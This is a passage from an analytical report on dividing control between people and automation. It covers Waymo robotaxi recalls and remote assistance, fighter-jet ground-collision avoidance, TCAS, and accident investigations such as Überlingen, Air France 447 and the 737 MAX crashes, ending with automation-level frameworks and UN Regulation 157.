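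The second recall was issued because the cars failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to by hand, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar, earlier fault in which cars stopped for a school bus but moved off before it had finished signalling. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane and slowed down but might not stop. In these three cases the cars responded to the hazard at first, so the fault was probably in how they decided what to do next, not simply in detecting the hazard.

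### How both can be true

Most drivers would recognise a row of cones across a lane and stay out of it. Waymo's cars have failed to do so, but this is compatible with their low crash rate, which would probably have stayed low even if the failures had ended badly. If each of the 13 entries into closed lanes in April and May had caused a serious injury, Waymo's total would have risen from 3 serious crashes to 16, still 72% below the 58 expected from human drivers. An average over 271 million miles can stay low despite a dangerous fault that affects a few hundred yards of road at a time.

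The people exposed to that fault would not have shared equally in the benefit. Closed lanes often contain road workers on foot, so this is the kind of shift in risk that Koopman and Widen expect the public to reject. The absence of collisions in the November recall is weak evidence that those workers were safe. If each entry had a 24% chance of a collision, 11 entries in a row would still pass without one about 5% of the time.

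The entries were also clustered, with 12 of the 13 in spring happening on just two days. One would expect this from a fleet running the same software. Human drivers make the same mistake, especially at badly marked roadworks, but a second driver who sees the cones will usually stay out.

Nobody has published how many closures Waymo cars handled correctly, or how often human drivers enter closed lanes. Without those figures we can't say how much worse the cars were than people, or whether they were worse at every kind of closure. But the available numbers show that the June recall didn't end the problem. Keeping the cars off freeways limits them to the streets where the evidence for their safety is strong. Hale reports that the November filing offered no final repair, so this restriction is the main protection for now.

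### Who is in control during remote assistance

Waymo's data page describes remote assistance as a way for its cars to get more information from a human agent in difficult or unusual situations. A car might send its camera views with a question about whether a lane is closed. The agent can answer the question, suggest a lane or, in harder cases, propose a path. Waymo says the software evaluates the advice and controls the steering and brakes throughout, including while waiting for an answer.

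Some other companies let a remote person drive the vehicle directly. Teoh and colleagues complain that federal crash reports use the same label for both arrangements, although a crash during remote driving may be the person's mistake. Waymo records no operator for its driverless crashes, while its former competitor Cruise recorded a remote one. A search of the database for crashes with no operator therefore returns almost only Waymo's.

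In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one agent for roughly 43 cars. That is enough only if few cars need help at once. Waymo put the typical one-way transmission delay at about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 30 m/s, a car travels 7.5 m in 250 milliseconds. The agent then has to understand the scene and answer, which probably takes several seconds, during which a car at that speed would travel well over 100 m.

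Remote assistance can therefore help a car waiting behind a parked delivery van, but not one 3 seconds from a stalled lorry. It also depends on the car's software detecting that the car needs help, so a car that classifies a closed lane as open will not request it.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the signals were out, some long enough to add to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service that evening.

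Waymo published an explanation three days later. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, and they went through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They could do this without help, but as a precaution from its early days of driverless service, the company had designed them to sometimes request a person's confirmation first. So many requests came in at once that the agents fell behind, and cars waited in the road for replies.

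The cars still drove themselves, but any car that would not cross without confirmation needed a person to provide it. This works well when cars meet unusual situations at different times, but in a power cut many cars need the same confirmation within minutes.

A simple model shows how quickly the delays can grow. Suppose $N$ cars are driving in the affected area, each needs confirmation after every $\tau$ seconds of driving, and each request takes one of $c$ agents $s$ seconds to answer. If requests arrive faster than the agents can handle them, every agent is always busy and each car gets an answer only once every $Ns/c$ seconds. It spends $\tau$ seconds of that time driving, so the time it spends stopped is

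$$\text{stopped time}=\frac{Ns}{c}-\tau$$

Suppose a service has 800 cars, each car drives for 5 minutes between requests, and an agent takes 20 seconds to answer each request. With 60 agents, the service can just about keep up. With 40, each stop lasts 100 seconds and about 200 cars are waiting at any moment. With 20, each stop lasts more than 8 minutes and about 500 cars are waiting. Halving the staff from 40 to 20 therefore makes each stop five times as long, which is why a service that is comfortably staffed on a normal day can fail suddenly.

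The easiest remedy is for the cars to request confirmation less often. If they needed it at only one dark signal in ten, the same 20 agents would be busy about a quarter of the time, and a car would rarely wait longer than the 20 seconds needed for an answer. Waymo chose this kind of solution, saying it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This removes a human check in the conditions where it had become a hazard, but a mistake in how the software handles dark signals could then affect the whole fleet.

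### A system that takes control from the pilot

With the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the person flies and the computer supervises, which reverses the usual arrangement. The US Air Force began using it on F-16 fighters in 2014. Hitting the ground in an aircraft that was working properly had been the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. Some had lost consciousness in a hard turn, when acceleration drains blood from the brain, and others had been concentrating on a target or had become disoriented.

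Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began at that moment. It compares this path with a stored terrain map, including a safety margin. The system does nothing until the predicted path reaches the margin. It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the acceleration of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 300 m/s at an angle of 50 degrees. In a 5 g pull-up, about 1 g goes into supporting the aircraft's weight, which leaves an acceleration $a$ of about 4 g to bend its path. If the speed stays constant, the height it loses while levelling out is

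$$h=\frac{v^2(1-\cos\gamma)}{a}\approx 820\text{ m}$$

where $v$ is the speed and $\gamma$ is the angle of the dive. Until the pull-up begins, the aircraft loses another 230 m every second. A warning that gave the pilot two seconds to respond would have to come 460 m higher than an automatic recovery, and an unconscious pilot would not respond at all.

The designers made the system act late because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers' priorities, in order, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the mission, and to avoid collisions. In flight tests, pilots who could see the ground coming normally began to recover about 1.5 seconds or more before the last possible moment. A system that waits until less than 1.5 seconds remain will seldom interrupt a pilot who is in control. The pilot can also override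 it with a switch on the control stick.

In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in Arizona, and his F-16 went into a steep dive at more than 600 knots. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out while his instructor was shouting over the radio for him to recover. By early 2019, officials had credited the system with saving seven aircraft and eight pilots (some F-16s have two seats). Later official totals have passed ten pilots.

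The system's late trigger makes these claims of prevented accidents fairly convincing, although such claims deserve some suspicion. When the system acts, the pilot has only a second or two left to recover without it, and the flight recorder shows whether the pilot had started to do so. The total still leaves out the number of flying hours involved and the crashes the system failed to prevent. A full evaluation would compare ground collisions per flying hour before and after 2014 and allow for changes in training and missions.

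Auto GCAS also performs an unusually easy task. The ground doesn't move, the terrain map is available in advance, and the right response is nearly always to pull up. A system that took control from a driver in traffic would have to choose between braking and swerving while other people were also deciding what to do.

### When airline pilots ignore an alert

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, is designed on the assumption that pilots begin to follow its instructions within five seconds. James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared this assumption with radar recordings from the Boston area in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007). Pilots responded as promptly and firmly as assumed in only 13% of cases. In 24%, they moved in the opposite direction. In most of the rest, they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently.

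Poor compliance removes much of the protection. Katz and colleagues give a 62-fold cut in risk when both crews respond and an 8-fold cut when only one aircraft is equipped. If each crew independently has a 75% chance of responding properly, and a crew that doesn't respond is no better off than one without the system, then both crews respond in about 56% of encounters, one in 38%, and neither in 6%. The overall reduction falls to about 8-fold. Flying the wrong way would reduce the protection further, because the two systems coordinate their instructions so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

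Pilots often have understandable reasons for ignoring an alert. They may see the other aircraft and judge that it will pass safely. An air traffic controller may have given them a different instruction, as happened before the Überlingen collision in 2002. Alerts are also common during approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together by design. Most encounters that trigger an alert would not end in a collision, so pilots who ignore one usually come to no harm and are falsely reassured, as they are when they fly on into bad weather and land safely.

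A pilot sometimes has information that the collision-avoidance system lacks, like Meehl's forecaster who has heard about the broken leg. But a pilot can also be looking at the wrong aircraft, and can't know what the other crew has been told to do. Radar recordings of compliance don't show which refusals were sensible and which were dangerous, because they record the aircraft's movements but not what the pilots saw. International rules now require pilots to follow the alert even when it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Airbus has gone further on some of its airliners by letting the autopilot fly the instruction, which removes slow and hesitant responses, though the pilots can still disconnect it.

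## What accident investigations show

Airliners carry recorders that store the crew's voices and hundreds of measurements, so after a crash investigators can often work out, second by second, what the pilots could see and what the computers were doing. NASA kept similarly detailed records of its Moon landings, including one in which a pilot overruled the computer's choice of landing site.

### Apollo 11

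On 20 July 1969 the lunar module of Apollo 11 was descending under computer control. It had started its final descent about 4 nautical miles farther along its track than planned, and according to NASA it was heading for a large crater with boulders 5 to 10 ft across, and some larger. Radar gave the computer the module's height and speed, but only the two astronauts could see the boulders.

During the Apollo 11 landing, Neil Armstrong had little time to look outside. The computer was overloaded, and its alarm went off three times in 40 seconds. The software dropped less important tasks and continued to guide the craft, but Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin still had to deal with the alarms. About 15 seconds after the third alarm, and 147 seconds before touchdown, Armstrong took control of the craft's orientation. Nine seconds later he switched the computer to a mode for controlling the rate of descent.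 He flew past a crater and looked for smooth ground. Nine seconds before he landed, Mission Control told him that in 30 seconds he would have to land at once or abort.

The computer was working throughout Armstrong's landing, which people often describe as manual. He used his hand controller to request a rate of rotation, and the computer fired the thrusters to produce it and held the craft steady when he let go. Each click of another switch changed the rate of descent by one foot per second, and the computer adjusted the engine to match. The NASA technical note *Lunar Module Pilot Control Considerations* describes this kind of control through the guidance system, with separate manual backups in case it failed.

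Armstrong was also well prepared to take over, because he had tested the manual controls little more than a minute before he needed them. A mission account reproduced by History Moments (2011) describes the crew switching to manual control earlier in the approach, checking that the craft responded, and switching back.

The same account concludes that an automatic descent would have ended in the boulder field, though the craft might have landed safely between boulders. No Apollo crew ever let the computer finish a landing, so Armstrong's landing can't be compared with an automatic one by the same kind of craft. Five of NASA's seven robotic Surveyor craft had already landed safely on the Moon without any means of detecting boulders, and boulders caused neither of the two losses. In 2013 China's Chang'e 3 hovered about 100 m above the surface, scanned the ground and chose a clear spot by itself.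 Armstrong's advantage seems to have been information that the computer of 1969 lacked but later computers could get.

### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 with 155 people aboard hit a flock of Canada geese just after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. The timeline below comes from the cockpit recordings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

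| Seconds after the bird strike | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Geese enter both engines at about 2,800 ft |
| 10 | Captain Chesley Sullenberger starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity |
| 12 | He takes control from the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles |
| 17 | He asks Skiles for the checklist for losing both engines |
| 60 | He turns down a runway at LaGuardia and says they may end up in the Hudson River |
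| 112 | He agrees to try Teterboro Airport in New Jersey |
| 134 | He says they can't reach it, and three seconds later chooses the river |
| 154 | He asks for the flaps, at about 270 ft |
| 212 | The aircraft lands on the river |

The engines' sensors could detect the loss of thrust but could not identify the damage that caused it. Fuel was still burning in both engines, so there was nothing to relight, yet Skiles spent 30 to 40 seconds trying because he was following the checklist. Airbus had written that checklist for failures above 20,000 ft, and the crew completed only about a third of it. In their simulator training, too, both engines failed at high altitude, at 25,000 ft, and at least one always restarted. Sullenberger had almost 20,000 hours of flying experience but had never practised this emergency, so his expertise resembled that of the pilots Kahneman and Klein describe as having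 fractionated expertise.

Investigators used a simulator to test whether the captain could have returned to an airport. The pilots in the tests knew what was coming. When they turned for a runway immediately after the strike, they landed safely in 8 of 15 usable runs. They did best on LaGuardia's runway 13, landing safely in five of seven attempts. One run failed when the investigators imposed a 35-second delay to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the damage and decide what to do.

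One failed run is weak evidence, because a delayed return with an even chance of success would still fail half the time. The flight data strengthen the conclusion. The aircraft peaked at about 3,060 ft, 19 seconds after the strike, and fell to 1,650 ft over the next 40 seconds, so it had lost nearly half its height by the time Sullenberger turned down LaGuardia.

Even an immediate return might have been a worse choice than landing on the river. If a failed attempt killed all 155 people aboard and nobody on the ground, the expected number of deaths would be about 72 (155 × 7/15) at the overall success rate of 8 in 15, and about 44 at the rate for runway 13. Turning back would then make sense only if the pilot expected a river landing to kill more people than that. Sullenberger seems to have reasoned in a similar way without the figures. ABC7 New York reports that he told investigators he did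 not turn back because "I cannot afford to be wrong." The NTSB concluded that the river gave the best chance of a survivable accident.

The computers helped with the landing but also limited what Sullenberger could do. In an A320, they interpret how the pilot moves the control stick. In their normal mode, they also prevent the aircraft from stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The aircraft stayed in this mode because Sullenberger had started the auxiliary power unit, even though the crew never reached that step on the checklist.

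Sullenberger believed he was holding a safe speed, but in the last 200 ft the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above a stall. A spoken low-speed warning probably did not sound because terrain warnings had priority, and 15 of those sounded in the last minute and a half. Sullenberger pulled the stick all the way back to soften the landing. The aircraft's protections let him do this without any risk of a stall, but they also raised the nose less than he commanded, even though about 3.5 degrees of margin remained. The aircraft descended at an angle of 3.4 degrees, far steeper than the half a degree Airbus had assumed, and the impact damaged the fuselage. In 11 of 12 usable simulator runs, other pilots also descended too steeply, at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees.

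Everyone survived, though five people were seriously injured. The outcome was partly luck, because the aircraft carried rafts that the flight did not require, it was daylight, and the first ferry arrived within about four minutes.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people were flying on crossing courses at 36,000 ft over southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision alarm that coordinates its instructions between two aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes the sequence of events.

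| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, just as the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down |
| 34 | The Boeing's pilot starts to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
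| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio, but the controller does not hear them |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 ft |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, found that the first pair of TCAS instructions would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. The controller's instruction might also have worked if TCAS had not acted. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 ft, the Tupolev's actual descent would have taken it about 1,100 ft beneath the Boeing. Together, the TCAS and controller instructions brought both aircraft down to the same height.

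The controller did not know that TCAS had given instructions. He was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. His visual collision warning and main telephone lines were off for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe could see the danger and tried 11 times to reach him. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to another flight. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, so it did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

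The Tupolev's crew had both instructions and argued briefly about them. A copilot with no assigned duties on the flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The crew had seen the Boeing's lights, but at a closing speed of about 365 m/s in the dark they could not judge its height or distance. The navigator thought it would pass beneath them. The controller then told them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

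One passage in the crew's manuals prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, while others described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions. The crew had studied TCAS in a classroom but never practised with it in a simulator. The BFU found the instructor's decision understandable from his point of view, but listed it as an immediate cause of the accident, along with the controller's late instruction. It also blamed the contradictory rules and night staffing.

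TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew went the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 ft apart in height in the new direction. These two aircraft never met that condition because they were descending at almost the same height. Before the accident, engineers had developed a modification that, according to Eurocontrol's simulations, would have reversed the instructions in time, provided that the Boeing's crew obeyed again.

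### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 ft. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the readings disagreed and switched off the autopilot, which was reasonable because they no longer had a reliable airspeed. They also changed to a mode without the stall protection that Sullenberger's aircraft had kept.

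One of the copilots took control within a second or two, which would count as an excellent response in a takeover experiment. But he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 ft and lost speed. It stalled less than a minute after the autopilot switched off. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the pilots never recognised the stall. The captain came back about 97 seconds after the autopilot switched off, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic at 263 seconds. All 228 people aboard died, according to Aviation Safety Network.

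The copilots still had enough information to fly safely. Their displays of height, engine power and nose angle were working, and the usual response to unreliable airspeed is to hold a known combination of power and nose angle. But neither had practised this at high altitude, where an aircraft responds more sharply to the controls. At one point both were moving their sticks without having agreed who was flying.

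The stall warning was confusing too. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds while the aircraft was entering the stall. Once the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data the warning depended on, and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed rose and the warning came back.

AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) summarises the French investigators' findings. Their sequence of events starts with the blocked tubes and the loss of the autopilot, followed by "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The investigators also looked at 13 other flights on which aircraft of the same family had lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising, all of which landed safely. The failed sensors therefore did not make a crash inevitable, though some of those crews also had trouble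 recognising what had happened.

For a minute or so after the readings failed, a computer could have held the nose angle and engine power it had just been using, instead of handing control to surprised pilots. That would have given the copilots time to understand the problem before they touched the controls.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It was supposed to act only when the wings met the air at a steep angle during manual flight. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight. A pilot could stop it by pressing the electric trim switches, which also moved the tail. Five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS acted again if the sensor reading was still high.

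On 29 October 2018 the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew could not know what was moving the tail.

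After that accident, Boeing told airlines how to respond. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced the same fault and used part of the procedure. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, then pushed it down again about 20 seconds after the first push began. At 35 seconds, the first officer called for the switches that cut electrical power to the tail, and the next MCAS command, at about 41 seconds, had no effect.

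But the tail was still in a nose-down position. The engines were near take-off power, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the hand wheel that moves the tail. At about 191 seconds the electric trim moved again, so the pilots must have switched its power back on. Nine seconds later MCAS lowered the nose once more. The aircraft crashed within a minute, and all 157 people aboard died.

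Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault, since their readings differed by far more than any real manoeuvre could explain. Boeing had relied on the pilots to notice and correct an unwanted movement of the tail, but its tests of how they would respond did not include the other warnings that a false reading would set off, such as the shaking of the control column that signals a stall. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the second crash to MCAS. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS was central but thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to how the crew had handled the aircraft.

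A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft the evening before, with the same faulty sensor. They switched off the electric trim, continued to Jakarta and landed safely. Their maintenance log entry did not mention the stall warning or that they had switched off the trim, so the next crew did not know about either.

### Information, time and control

| Case | Where the decisive information was | Time available | How control passed |
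|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 11 | With the astronauts, who could see the boulders | 147 s from Armstrong's takeover to touchdown | Smoothly, after a test |
| US Airways 1549 | With the pilots, who could see the river and their height | 212 s from strike to landing | Smoothly, in 12 s and with a spoken call |
| Überlingen | In the two TCAS units, which had coordinated their instructions | 36 s from the TCAS instructions to the collision | One crew followed TCAS and the other a controller who did not know about it |
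| Air France 447 | On the pilots' remaining displays | Under 60 s to the stall, 263 s to impact | Suddenly, and later both pilots used the controls |
| 737 MAX | In the disagreement between the two sensors | About 6 minutes for Lion Air, under 4 for Ethiopian | MCAS kept taking control back |

More time did not reliably help pilots, because it is useful only if they can spend it on the right problem. The crew of Air France 447 had more time before impact than Sullenberger did, but their best chance to prevent the stall lasted less than a minute. The captain of Lion Air 610 kept his aircraft flying for several minutes, but countering MCAS left him little attention for finding out what was wrong.

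Giving the decision to whoever has the best information is a sensible rule, but it is hard to apply in flight. It would have given the decision to Armstrong rather than his computer, and to TCAS rather than the controller. But the Tupolev's instructor did not know that the controller's information about the Boeing was out of date, and MCAS could not detect that its sensor was wrong. The rule therefore has to be settled before the emergency, by someone who knows what each person and system will be able to detect.

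In the two rescues, everyone knew who was controlling what, and this is the clearest difference from the four crashes. Sullenberger announced that he was taking the aircraft, and Armstrong and his computer had separate jobs. This is consistent with Bainbridge and the takeover experiments. But people described each handover as smooth or confused after they knew the outcome, which could have affected their descriptions.

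### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war and rate how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who were told which outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than other readers did. An accident report can suffer from both hindsight bias and the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey measured, which affects how good a decision seems rather than how predictable its result seems.

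After US Airways Flight 1549 ditched, CBS News ran the headline "NTSB: Sully Could Have Made it Back to LaGuardia", although its article explained that ditching had been the better choice. A pilot who knew at once that both engines were beyond repair could have made it back. Sullenberger did not know that, and neither did his first officer, Skiles, when he tried to relight them.

The same recording could have supported a harsher verdict. Sullenberger agreed to try Teterboro and gave up on it 22 seconds later. He also flew the final approach too slowly without realizing it. If the fuselage had broken apart and people had drowned, critics would probably have called the change of plan indecision and the low speed a serious error. Because everyone lived, they look like flexible thinking and an understandable lapse.

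Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by reconstructing what each person knew at each moment. Johnson's *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) did this by building separate views of the timeline for the two crews and the controller. The Tupolev's crew knew that a controller with radar had twice ordered an urgent descent, and nobody had told them that the Boeing was descending as well. Their decision to descend was still wrong, but many crews with the same training might have made it. Simulator trials also help if the pilots don't know what is about to happen. In the flight 1549 trials the pilots did know, and the 35-second delay only partly made up for this.

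### The flights nobody investigates

Investigators mostly study failures and a few famous rescues. They seldom hear about flights where a pilot noticed a fault and corrected it, or where an automatic system prevented an accident that nobody knew was coming. This makes it very difficult to tell from accident reports how much a confused handover increases the danger.

Suppose there are 10,000 handovers from automation to pilots and 10 of them end in accidents. Investigators find that 9 of the 10 were confused. That sounds like strong evidence, but it depends on how common confused handovers are on safe flights:

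| Share of all handovers that are confused | Accident rate when confused | Accident rate when smooth | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,000 | 81-fold |
| 90% | 9 in 9,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None |

The accident reports would be identical in both rows. Only data from ordinary flights could show which row is right, and airlines rarely publish such data.

Investigators sometimes look for the missing cases, as they did with the 13 other flights that lost their airspeed readings. The NTSB also counted bird strikes from 1990 to 2008 and found 108 that damaged two engines of a turbine-powered aircraft, against 3,239 that damaged one. Hardly any of those 108 are well known. The damage was often minor, but the count shows how unrepresentative the single famous case is.

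Selection probably distorts the comparison between people and machines as well. A pilot who saves an aircraft can be interviewed and has a story to tell. An autopilot that holds its course through thousands of hours of bad weather gets no such attention, although its rare failures do. But the Lion Air crew who landed safely in Jakarta would be almost unknown if the same aircraft had not crashed the next morning. Nobody can say which way the overall bias runs without counting the uneventful flights under both human and automated control.

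Selection matters much less when the question is whether a failure can happen at all. After the Lion Air crash, it was clear that one bad sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, but not how often this would happen or how many crews would cope. In December 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that, without a repair, the fault would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within 10 seconds. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash happened three months later.

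## How designers and regulators divide control

Boeing let MCAS move the tail without the pilots' approval and relied on them to notice if it was wrong. Designers make a similar choice for every function they automate, and regulators increasingly make it for them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a widely used scheme for describing these choices.

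### Four stages, each with its own level

One scheme splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers set the level of automation separately for each stage. The scale for decisions has ten levels. At level 1 the person gets no help from the computer. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

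On most airliners, TCAS gathers and analyses information by itself and suggests one manoeuvre (level 4), which the pilot carries out. Airbus automated this last stage as well by letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre.

Parasuraman and colleagues advise designers to consider first how each level of automation would affect the person's workload, awareness and skill, then how reliable the automation is and how much harm its mistakes could do. They are more cautious about automating risky decisions than about automating the handling of the information behind them, because people who no longer make the decisions are less ready to take over. They make an exception when a person has no time to respond.

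In a car approved under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the levels can change within seconds. The automated lane-keeping system drives on motorways while the driver does something else.

| Stage | Cruising | After the car asks the driver to take over | When a collision is imminent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Car | Car and driver | Car |
| Analysing it | Car | Car and driver | Car |
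| Deciding | Car, but the driver can override it | Car, until the driver takes over | Car, sometimes against the driver's input |
| Acting | Car | Car, until the driver takes over | Car |

The scheme describes a design well but is less good at predicting how people will behave in it. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber, who ran the experiment with coloured boxes, that such models may not describe operators in complex systems. They want researchers to study the problems of real workplaces instead of artificial tasks.

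### Ways to share the work

A person can choose the goal and leave the steering to the machine, as a robotaxi passenger does. Goals usually change slowly and often depend on things only the person knows. In *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) tested a version in which the operator can also change the route on the way. When the operator moved the joystick, the robot estimated which region ahead they wanted to reach and planned a new path through it. Ten people who tried it on a real robot spent 60.4% less time giving commands than when they drove the robot directly, and the robot kept 13.2% farther from obstacles. A simpler form of shared control cut command time by about 56%, so most of the time saved came from sharing control in some form.

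A machine can also steer and signal a person for help when its confidence is low, as robotaxis do with remote assistance. People then don't have to watch a vehicle that rarely requires their help.

In a third arrangement, a person steers within limits that the machine enforces, such as the stall protection on Sullenberger's A320. The person still decides where to go, and the limits block a few actions that are nearly always wrong, though they can also block a useful one.

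The machine can act alone in the last seconds before a crash, as the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does when a fighter jet is about to hit the ground. This is easiest to justify when the right action is obvious and the person gets control back afterwards.

If the driver doesn't respond or a part fails, a car can bring itself to a stop. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent. Stopping isn't always safe even for a car, because one that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind.

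Driver assistance that steers while the driver supervises is harder to justify. Bocharov (2021) describes two main risks. A poor system needs constant correction, and a very good one leads the driver to stop supervising. Improving the system therefore reduces the first risk but increases the second, at least until the car no longer needs a supervisor.

### Learning when to ask for help

A designer can write fixed rules for when a machine should ask for help, such as requesting confirmation at a dark traffic signal, but must then foresee every difficulty. Igbinedion (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, instead trained a robot to decide when to ask. In simulation, the robot moved through buildings using an unchanging navigation policy. At each step, a small second network used the features that the policy had extracted from the camera image to decide whether to continue or ask an expert,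 which was a program that knew the shortest path.

The second network earned reward for making progress and reaching the goal, and paid a penalty for each request:

$$\text{penalty}=\lambda\,(1-c)\,\frac{h}{h+a}$$

Here $h$ and $a$ are the numbers of steps taken so far by the expert and the robot, and $c$ is the gap between the network's probabilities for requesting help and for continuing. The penalty for a request was therefore larger if the two probabilities were close or the expert had already taken many steps. The designer sets how strongly to discourage requests by choosing $\lambda$.

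| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Runs that reached the goal | Share of the work done by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| No expert available | 52.3% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 62.2% | 12.6% |
| 0.5 | 90.6% | 30.0% |
| 0 | 95.9% | 71.4% |

Raising the expert's share from 12.6% to 30% added 28 percentage points to the success rate, while raising it further to 71.4% added only 5 more. Igbinedion then tested the robot in a simulated building unlike those in its training, with help from one real person who knew the building. The robot reached the goal in 93% of runs with help and in fewer than 10% without it, though there were few runs with help. Unlike a car in traffic, a simulated robot loses very little by waiting for an answer.

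The best threshold for asking depends on that delay. Suppose the machine's own choice has a probability $p$ of causing a serious mistake with cost $C$. Asking costs $D$ in delay, and the person's answer causes the same mistake with probability $q$. Asking is worthwhile when

$$p>q+\frac{D}{C}$$

If $C$ is 1,000, $q$ is 1% and a 20-second wait costs 10, the machine should ask when $p$ is above 2%. If the assistants are busy and the wait grows to 8 minutes, with its cost rising in proportion, the threshold rises to 25%. A machine with a fixed threshold would therefore ask too often during a citywide power cut, when the assistants are busy. Asking is pointless, whatever the value of $p$, if the vehicle will reach the hazard before the answer arrives.

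Raising the uncertainty threshold for referring decisions to a person saves time but misses more mistakes. Suppose a machine would make 100 serious mistakes in 10,000 decisions. A low threshold refers 1,000 decisions, including 90 of the mistakes, while a high threshold refers 100 decisions, including 50 of the mistakes. At 20 seconds per decision, the 900 extra referrals take 5 hours and give a person the chance to prevent 40 more mistakes, or 7.5 minutes for each. That is worth the time if the mistakes could injure someone, but not if they are only wrong turns. The low threshold still misses 10 mistakes because the machine rates its uncertainty about those decisions as too low to refer them.

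A robot can also learn from human corrections so that it needs fewer of them. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *APPLI*, had a person follow a robot round an obstacle course and take over four times, twice because it was stuck and twice because it was driving poorly. The robot then found planner settings that imitated each correction. It used them only when its confidence that it recognised the situation was at least 0.8, and otherwise kept its default settings. On a new course, its average time over five runs fell from 109 to 59 seconds. When it learned from a demonstration of the whole course instead, it was slightly slower, at 62 seconds, possibly because the person drove too cautiously where the robot was already doing well.

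### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it. It covers roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the regulation has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h, provided the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

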